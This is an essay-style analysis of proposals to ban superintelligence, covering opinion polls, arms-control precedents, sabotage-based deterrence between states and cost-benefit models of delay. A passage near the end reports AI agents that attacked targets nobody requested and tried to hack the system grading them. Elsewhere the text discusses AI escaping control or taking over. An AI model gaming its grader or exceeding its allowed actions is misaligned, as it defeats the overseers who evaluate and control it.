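| August 2023 | American voters | AI Policy Institute, YouGov | Slow AI down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| 2023 | American adults | AI Policy Institute, YouGov | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| October 2023 | British voters | ControlAI, YouGov | Should public policy prevent superintelligent AI? | 60% yes |
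| January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | ControlAI, YouGov | Prohibit AI that is smarter than humans, that improves itself, or that can break out of its environment? | 60%, 63% and 75% in favour |
| September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 30% never, 34% only once safe |
| September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely American voters | Data for Progress | Temporary pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
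| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 American adults, and over 2,000 people in each of five other countries | Politico, Public First | Pause more powerful AI or continue? | US: 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know. All six: 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 American adults | CBS News, YouGov | What should happen to AI development? | Most would slow it, very few would stop it completely |
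| September 2026 | British adults | LBC, Opinium | What should happen to the most powerful AI? | 37% pause until stronger safeguards, 18% stop altogether |
| September 2026 | 1,000 registered American voters | Bryson Gillette | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| September 2026 | American adults | AP and NORC | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

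The questions changed too much for this table to show a trend. Bryson Gillette's figure fell from 64% in 2025 to 58% in 2026, but the earlier figure includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, and the later survey covered only registered voters. ControlAI found 60% in Britain twice, fifteen months apart, but it asked about preventing superintelligence the first time and prohibiting smarter-than-human AI the second.

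### What the question would forbid

People object more to systems that sound more powerful. In the 2025 American poll, 17% would never allow expert-level AI, and 30% would never allow superhuman AI. The "bought in" share barely moved, so the stronger definition mostly turned cautious people into outright opponents. If a poll left superintelligence undefined, respondents could imagine anything from a better chatbot to a machine that rules the world.

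Support also rises when the thing to be banned sounds like an accident. Among ControlAI's British respondents, 75% would prohibit AI that can break out of its environment, 63% self-improving AI, and 60% AI that is smarter than humans. The last two figures suggest that Casar's idea of a short bill against recursive self-improvement might be about as popular as a ban on superintelligence, at least in Britain. ControlAI also reported that 73% favoured halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. The word "quick" probably explains some of the 13-point gap between that figure and support for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI, since a person can dislike haste without wanting a ban.

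Bryson Gillette's 2026 poll asked whether companies should build AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and 58% opposed the idea. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Some of the 58% may therefore have objected mainly to companies building it, and might have answered differently about an international laboratory such as GUARD, which *A Narrow Path* proposes.

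The words "until proven safe" make a poll question easy to agree with, because rejecting them sounds like accepting something unsafe. *Instead of Listening to Americans*, by the American advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 79% of voters want AI companies to prove that their systems are safe before release. An opponent of prohibition could support that requirement, which is a licensing rule like the one Tegmark defended against Ball.

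People who agree on the condition may also disagree about who decides whether a developer has met it. In the 2025 poll, Bryson Gillette asked 16 questions about what AI can already do and sorted respondents by their scores. The lowest-scoring group most often wanted technology companies to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, while higher scorers preferred scientific organisations and government regulators. A respondent in the lowest group could choose "only after confirming it can be controlled" and accept a company's own assurance, which supporters of the Statement would not.

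### Yes-or-no questions and choices between options

Data for Progress asked about a package, so respondents who wanted the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both. The pause was probably the more popular part. In the 2025 poll, 64% supported an immediate pause, close to the package's 68%, but only 30% chose "never" for superhuman AI when they could choose a conditional answer instead. The package result is good evidence that voters did not mind a permanent ban enough to reject the pause, but much weaker evidence that two-thirds of them wanted a permanent ban. The Data for Progress poll also came out two weeks before Sanders introduced the bill, whose definition of superintelligence changed in the meantime.

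Few people choose a total halt when a poll also offers a milder option. Opinium found that 18% of British adults favoured stopping work on the most powerful systems altogether, while about twice as many favoured a pause until stronger safeguards are in place. CBS found that an even smaller share of Americans wanted to stop AI completely, though its question covered AI in general, including products people already use. These results are consistent with the 60% support for a prohibition that ControlAI found, because its respondents could oppose a prohibition but could not choose a delay instead.

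Offering a "don't know" option can also lower the headline figure substantially without changing anyone's mind. In Politico's American poll, 48% supported a pause, 31% supported continuing and 22% did not know. Among people who picked a side, 61% wanted a pause, which is close to the figures that campaign groups report. In the Data for Progress poll, only 7% neither supported nor opposed the package, so its respondents may have included many whom Politico's format would have counted as undecided.

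Politico also asked people to choose between two positions, each with a reason attached. In Irtafax's paraphrase, one was that AI has already come far enough and further improvement needs a pause, and the other was that work on more powerful models should continue because they will bring great benefits. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% chose a pause and 40% chose continuing. A few days earlier, Data for Progress found 63% of Republicans in favour of the Sanders package. Republicans and Trump voters are not identical groups, but they overlap enough that the different questions probably explain most of the gap.

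The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes towards AI and animals, used a third format. Its survey, reported in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Another statement called for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. In the questions about slowing AI, the researchers guarded against this by including a statement that opposed slower development and reversing its score. All three statements about bans favoured them, so habitual agreement would make bans look more popular than they are.

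### China and lost benefits

Many objections to a ban concern its drawbacks, which supporters' polls can leave out. Demand Progress found 57% of voters in favour of more government oversight of AI companies "even if it means slower AI progress". That is 22 points below its figure for proof of safety, though the two questions also concern different policies. Gallup found more tolerance of delay in 2025, when 80% of Americans surveyed chose keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Both polls are about regulation, and a ban would have greater drawbacks than regulation.

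Respondents in the 2025 superhuman AI poll rated reasons to build it. Solving major scientific challenges was rated a good reason by 67%, and competition with other countries by 59%. People evidently saw benefits and mostly still wanted to wait, which counts in the poll's favour. But the description of superhuman AI did not include the possibility that another country would build it during an American ban.

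Competition matters most to Trump's supporters. Irtafax reports that nearly half of his 2024 voters thought the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Among all adults, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten told AP and NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could rate these two goals separately, and they might answer differently if they had to choose between a ban and Chinese superiority. A poll meant to measure support for a unilateral American ban would have to offer that choice.

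### What experiments show about wording

The best way to measure the effect of wording is to split a sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question, so that only the wording differs. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on banning superintelligence. The closest results on AI come from comparing polls about the pause proposed in 2023.

YouGov asked Americans about the six-month pause in different ways and found support between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked about it in more neutral terms and found 51%, and suggested that the wording might explain the lower figure. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the AI Policy Institute also tried two versions of its question about slowing AI. In the shorter version, 72% favoured slowing down and 8% favoured speeding up. In the more detailed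 version, 72% still favoured slowing down, but 15% favoured speeding up. The effects of wording were modest, and a majority favoured caution in every version.

In its 2018 survey of Americans, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran experiments that randomly assigned people to different versions of the questions with equal probability (*Appendix B*), but these concerned AI in general rather than a ban. The same survey asked about developing machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human (*High-level machine intelligence*), which 31% supported and 27% opposed. The 2025 poll found that 57% would never allow expert-level AI or would make it wait, but it was taken seven years later, and its description was longer and mentioned a controversy over serious risks.

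Experiments on other subjects have found much larger effects, and some of them bear directly on a ban:

- **Forbidding and not allowing.** In 1940, American pollsters asked one sample whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy and a similar sample whether it should allow them. Among people with an opinion, 54% would forbid the speeches, but 75% would not allow them. A poll asking whether companies should be "allowed" to build superintelligence might therefore find more support for a ban than one that used the word "prohibit".
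- **Agreeing with a statement.** In the 1970s, about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. When researchers made others choose between the two causes, 46% blamed individuals.
- **Earlier questions.** In 1948, 36% of Americans would let Communist reporters work in the United States if interviewers asked about that first. The figure was 73% among people who had just considered whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters.

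Question order could also have affected the 2025 poll. Respondents rated "potential extinction of humanity" and loss of control as reasons not to build superhuman AI, and they also rated the benefits. If they did this before giving their overall position, both the risks and the benefits would have been fresh in their minds, so it is hard to guess the direction or size of any effect.

Mentioning a downside in the question can change answers just as much. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein, but only 43% did if it meant thousands of American casualties. People probably had firmer opinions about a possible war than they do about superintelligence, because war is a more familiar subject.

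### How firmly people hold these views

Rethink Priorities warned that some answers to its 2023 poll might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked. In the late 1970s, about a third of people surveyed in Cincinnati gave an opinion on a Public Affairs Act that did not exist. Superintelligence does not exist either, and most people know it from films. A truck driver whom AP interviewed about its poll mentioned *Terminator* and said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

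Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In Politico's American poll, 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause. So at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause, which seems strange unless they used "moderate risk" loosely or thought a pause would not help. In the 2025 poll, at least 37% of adults must have supported both "slow, heavily regulated" development and an immediate pause. Someone could want a pause followed by slow development, but that would not explain why regulating AI like software, which faces fairly light rules, was at least as popular as the pause. Many respondents probably approved of any option that sounded careful.

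The Future of Life Institute emphasises that better-informed people want more caution. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 72% of the group that scored highest on a test of AI knowledge would never build superhuman AI or would delay it, compared with 49% of the lowest-scoring group. But many people got the questions on whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown wrong, and anyone who had followed the debate about AI risk would have had an advantage. Other measures of knowledge point the opposite way. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI.

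Another reason for caution is that the polls with the most direct questions about superintelligence came from groups that want a ban or stricter rules. Data for Progress is also politically aligned with the bill it tested. Professional pollsters did the fieldwork, so the sponsors probably exerted influence mostly through the questions they asked and the numbers they promoted. For instance, ControlAI's summary of its 2025 survey gives the share in favour of each measure but not the shares opposed or undecided.

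However, news organisations and universities with no stake in a ban have found the same unease. AP and NORC found that 64% of respondents think AI is developing too fast. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But the independent polls have not found a majority for permanently ending development when respondents could choose something less drastic.

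### How much the issue matters to voters

People can support a policy without caring much about it. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, half of Americans backed a pause, but 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Concern has grown since then. Opinium found that almost a quarter of British adults had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings about it, which is a stronger sign of conviction than supporting a policy in a poll.

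Mousicos suggested in an article that opposition to superintelligence could influence the American midterm elections. The survey behind the article measured what voters thought of superintelligence, but not whether they would put it ahead of prices or health care. AP and NORC's poll has the same limitation. Eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritise human control, but they could rate every goal as highly important. About as many gave that rating to protecting workers, and most gave it to the environment and the economy.

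AP and NORC also found that few Americans thought either party would handle AI better. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue have little reason to choose between them because of it. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. If the Democrats make a ban a central demand, as Ansari wants, the parties may become easier to tell apart, but Republicans who now support a pause may turn against it, because people often adopt their party's view on subjects they have not thought much about.

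### Which proposals have public support

The polls show more support for a delay than for any particular way of ending it. The 30% who chose "never" in 2025 gave an answer consistent with the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill, and another 34% gave one consistent with a conditional ban, as in the Statement. Either version could draw support from most of this 64% as long as the choice was between a ban and building superintelligence now. The group might split if scientists declared superintelligence safe, because nearly half of its members had said that nobody should ever build it. If "strong public buy-in" means that most people want to go ahead, the United States was far from it in 2025, when only 16% were "bought in".

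Measures that would help enforce a ban are popular in Britain. ControlAI found that 76% favoured monitoring large computing clusters and 71% favoured licences. In 2023 it found 78% support for a global watchdog. None of the figures in these polls concerns the harsher parts of the proposals, such as a ceiling on training that most leading models already exceed, limits on what researchers may publish, or air strikes on data centres in countries that refuse to join. A politician who cited the 64% figure as support for the draft treaty would be claiming consent to measures that respondents were not asked about.

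Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Politico's poll adds Canada, France, Germany and Spain, where roughly half the public also wanted a pause. All six are rich democracies allied with one another, so public opinion there is a poor guide to opinion in India or China. The Chinese government could also join or reject a treaty without consulting its public.

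## Whether a ban could hold between rival states

Perhaps the strongest objection to a ban is that it would stop only the countries that obeyed it. If the United States gave up superintelligence alone, its lead would pass to whoever carried on, most likely China. The Chinese government could reason the same way about stopping first. Each expects the other to continue, so neither stops, even if both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

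### The argument from rivalry

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this argument with numerical scores before disputing it. If two governments both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each government therefore scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2 when they could have scored 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

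The numbers depend on the assumptions that AGI is feasible soon, that the first country to control it would gain enough power to dominate every other state, and that the rival is already racing or likely to start.

"Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he worried about giving up the American edge and thought that winning would itself help with the risks. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks have also voiced concern that China is eroding the American lead. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire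 AGI.

Later in September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump said the United States led by a year or more and ruled out "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His estimate weakens the case against a short pause, since a country a year ahead could stop for six months and still lead, but not the case against a ban with no end date.

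### Whether an uncontrolled superintelligence is a prize

Supporters of a ban reply that a country gains nothing by building a system it cannot control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even a winner who kept control might not dominate its rivals, who could steal the model or sabotage the project. To account for both points, they lower the score for racing alone to 3 and the score for a mutual race to 1. Racing then scores no better than holding back if the rival holds back. But if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so under these scores a government that was at all unsure of its rival would still race.

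The argument reverses only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, which depends on the chance of losing control. Suppose the original scores measured how good each outcome is, and a loss of control would leave every country at minus 10. A government that trusted its rival to hold back would then race only if it put the chance of losing control below about 7%. It would hold back at 10%, which Scher and colleagues cite as a common estimate, and race at Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01%.

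A government that was certain its rival would race might still race too, because the danger would exist whatever it did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that starting a race makes the other side more likely to join. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence in China's rhetoric or investment that it was racing to AGI. China's plans may have changed since.

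The reply therefore depends on how much leaders fear losing control of superintelligence. Trump does not seem to share that fear. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said in September. Leaders who do share it may still take the risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that officials who fear losing to a rival could accept a double-digit chance of disaster (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic bomb test.

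### Chips as leverage

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI answers the question about China differently. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* proposes a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. The coalition would start with bilateral agreements, backed by the threat of retaliation and the West's control over chips.

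Control over the supply of advanced chips is real, since Taiwanese and Dutch companies dominate two of the hardest steps in making them. But smugglers have already brought many chips into China, and the American government is using its leverage for a purpose other than enforcing a ban. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would let outsiders rent monitored chips.

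China also has leverage. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The United States could probably get more cooperation by offering China chips in exchange for inspections than by withholding them to stay ahead. Trump has shown no interest in such a deal. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit.

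A ban in the leading country might also slow its followers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that developers who are behind can train their models on the answers of better models, which is often easier than advancing the frontier. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would have fewer models better than their own to train on. This would slow China somewhat, but it would not stop a country determined to continue.

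### Tying a national ban to a treaty

A country can also stop first and use its example to get a treaty. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its programme. The United States did not lose much by stopping, because it still had nuclear weapons and its generals had never relied on biological ones. A country that gave up superintelligence while its rival cheated could lose far more.

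A legislature could reduce the risk of stopping alone by passing a ban that took effect only when other named countries adopted one. The pause in the American bill would take effect whatever other countries did. Aguirre's plan is closer to a conditional ban, because the United States would stop first and warn that it might resume if others refused to follow. A permanent ban would weaken that warning, since a government that has promised never to build superintelligence cannot credibly threaten to start again.

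### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that states may restrain one another without a ban. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is a Meta executive whose later essay a congresswoman cited in support of a ban.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when a rival is close to superintelligence, a state has good reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Each government knows that the others would wreck its project, so none tries to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and claim that it already describes the position of the great powers.

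A state could respond in steps:

1. Its spies would read the developers' messages and find out what the project was doing.
2. Its hackers or agents would secretly spoil the training run, for example by making chips fail more often.
3. It would openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with hacking tools.
4. It would bomb the data centre.
5. It would threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.

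Data centres would be difficult to defend, because missiles can hit any that are above ground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. They also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

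*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium as unworkable. Supporters expect countries to stop once a system shows dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on, and "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". This is a good objection to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but it is weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which includes inspections and, as a last resort, air strikes.

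Governments would want inspections under MAIM too, so that nobody bombed a data centre that was only running a chatbot. But the treaty sets a numerical limit on training, while MAIM lets each state decide when a rival has become too dangerous. The schemes also end differently, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect the MAIM standoff to give way to a slow, internationally supervised project to build superintelligence, with the benefits shared by negotiation.

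Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that deterrence could work for a while but doubt that it would last. Sabotage does little to stop methods and chips from improving, and those improvements would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If companies' security became good enough to defeat hackers and spies, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden system there, and this could lead to nuclear war. They concede that an unrestrained race might be just as likely to cause one.

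MAIM also probably does not describe the current situation. Deterrence requires each side to know what the other will not tolerate. News reports on the Trump–Xi summits of 2026 describe tariff cuts and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no warnings about data centres. Governments may have given such warnings in private.

### What arms-control treaties achieved

Supporters of a ban often point out that countries have restricted terrible weapons before. The record is mixed, and it depends heavily on what inspectors could see:

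| Agreement | What members could check | Who cheated | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Declared nuclear material, and secret sites only after stronger rules in the 1990s | Iraq, Libya and North Korea | Nine countries have the bomb, and four of those never joined or left |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Missiles and bases, by satellite and inspection | Russia, which built a banned missile | The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019 |
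| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Almost nothing, because it has no inspectors | The Soviet Union, for about two decades | Few governments openly defend such weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Declared stockpiles and chemical factories | Syria, and Russia according to Britain | Members had destroyed every declared stockpile by 2023 |

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems for three kinds of nuclear agreement: rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. Earlier, weaker systems had failed. Inspectors checked the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq came close to building a bomb at sites it had not declared. The discovery persuaded governments to let inspectors look for secret facilities.

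Baker thinks governments could check large AI training runs about as well as they have checked nuclear weapons, if they first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets. Countries might object to revealing where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. He recommends starting with a limited system of checks and strengthening it later, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one.

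His conclusion applies to thousands of specialised chips, not to research on better methods. Such research looks more like biological weapons work, which a country can do in a small laboratory that resembles a civilian one. Western governments failed to prove what the Soviet programme was doing even after an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

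The draft treaty borrows its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member asked for one in that convention's first 25 years, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation.

A ban on superintelligence might also have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most people count as a success although nine countries have nuclear weapons. If a single superintelligence could escape control and kill everyone, the ban would have to stop every attempt to build one. Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation. A country that breaks its nuclear promises still has to make enough material for a bomb, while the owner of a very large chip cluster could finish a training run above the draft treaty's ceiling within hours.

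### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

In public, China is cautious about the risks of AI and hostile to American leadership. On 14 September, after American executives called for a slowdown and Dario Amodei described a Chinese lead as a danger to the United States, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The next day he called for safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), which also reports that China had just published a new version of its AI safety framework.

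None of this amounts to support for a ban. Xi has also urged countries to use open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), whereas *A Narrow Path* would end the open release of the most powerful models. China might accept a ban that exempted weaker open models, but no Chinese official appears to have proposed one.

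Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In September they agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included this agreement. On the same visit, Trump promised to block "any form of globalist regulation".

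At the United Nations in September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). By November, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed the declaration.

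Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. They called on governments to agree within a year on a framework to manage AI risks, with independent tests of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

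Other countries may not have to wait for those two. President Macron of France told the summit that AI companies should accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market, dpa-AFX reports. Aguirre similarly wants countries to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Such rules in a large enough market could change how companies build the products they sell there, but would have little effect on a military project or on a company that kept a superintelligence for its own use.

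## Whether a ban would do more good than harm

Some objections to a ban would remain even if every country complied. A ban would delay any benefits of superintelligence, and the danger the ban is meant to prevent may be distant or imaginary. Someone would need the power to enforce it, and chips and methods could keep improving until it ended.

### What waiting costs people alive today

Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed argument for hurrying in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, although his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of the technology. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease soon will. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

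His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 years of life on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to a life, the limit would drop to 33%.

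People could also wait for the launch to become safer, so in later models he estimates how long they should wait. On his figures, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of delay. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year and the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points. Deaths during that year offset only about 1.25 of those points, because a person who dies loses a long life that was only 50% likely. Waiting stays worthwhile for about nine years, until the risk is down to about 19%. If the risk starts at 10% instead, a year of waiting lowers it by one point, but the loss from deaths is more than two points, so launching at once is better in the model. Scher and colleagues think that a 10% risk justifies a worldwide treaty.

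Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. These favour longer waits, but he still finds that the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

Bostrom's results depend heavily on his models counting only the interests of people already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction is a much greater loss than individual deaths during a delay, because it would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. In 2003, he found that very long delays could be worthwhile on that view, provided they lowered the risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he appears to have written that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He also warns in the paper that his results do not settle policy by themselves.

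Even among the living, the comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have an operation, whereas a decision to build superintelligence would be made for eight billion people. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people with long, comfortable lives ahead of them. But not all older people want to hurry. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). The Statement's demand for public support would at least give reluctant people a say.

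The other reply to Bostrom is Aguirre's claim that Tool AI can deliver nearly all the benefits. By Bostrom's own calculation, if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years without AGI, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. But he doubts that weaker AI will bring such gains quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. Trials would also delay a superintelligence's first treatments, unless governments waived them.

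Nobody knows whether curing ageing requires a mind better than the best human scientists, or just many more scientists as good as the best. If more scientists would be enough, a ban that permits AGI would do little harm, but one that also forbids AGI, as Aguirre's rules and the American bill's list of traits would in practice, could do a great deal.

### Doubts about the danger

Some critics think there is nothing to ban yet. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Cole Donovan (2025) compared the promises about superintelligence with those about fusion power, where utopia always seems to be one more round of investment away. Donovan doubted that today's chips and models were the right technology, called the models "bad at math", and complained that nobody knew how to measure a superintelligence.

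The complaint about measurement has held up, but the one about mathematics has not. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has passed several computer checks, and independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid, according to *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* in the Free Press Journal.

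Two days later, Alexandr Wang of Meta based his essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on this result. He argues that AI research takes much less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will soon automate it and improve themselves faster than people can follow. He says the remaining obstacles to surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

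Those obstacles may be larger than they seem. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times and have a computer check each attempt, but a drug trial takes years however clever its designer is. The proof is therefore strong evidence that models can reason better than most experts, but weaker evidence that they will soon outperform people at everything. The proof also supports Wang's worry about AI research, since much of that work is writing and testing code.

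Wang also called it lazy thinking for the industry to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. He added the next day that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). If he is right, opponents of a ban lose inevitability as one of their easiest arguments. But Wang himself asked for better leadership. He praised Meta for delaying its Muse model and repeated Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to use most of their computation for customers instead of self-improvement.

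Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because of how they evolved, they wrote, and engineers need not build it into machines.

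The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that a machine can do harm without wishing to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes OpenAI's agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, sacrificed its own members for the group and tried to hack the system that graded it. The agents did little damage, and a sceptic can reasonably treat the episode as a security failure that better engineering would prevent. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

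Sceptics and campaigners therefore disagree about whether this kind of misbehaviour will become more dangerous as models improve or developers will fix it along the way. They also disagree about who has to prove their case. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, pointed out in 2023 that societies do not pause most new technologies. A reader of Belrose's essay replied on LessWrong that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who admits a significant risk from AI has met the burden of proof.

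If the danger turns out to be overstated, some bans would do more harm than others. If superintelligence is 50 years away, a ban on superintelligence alone would do almost no harm until then. The draft treaty, however, would immediately stop most large training runs, and the American bill would ban existing products that have the traits it lists.

### The power needed to enforce a ban

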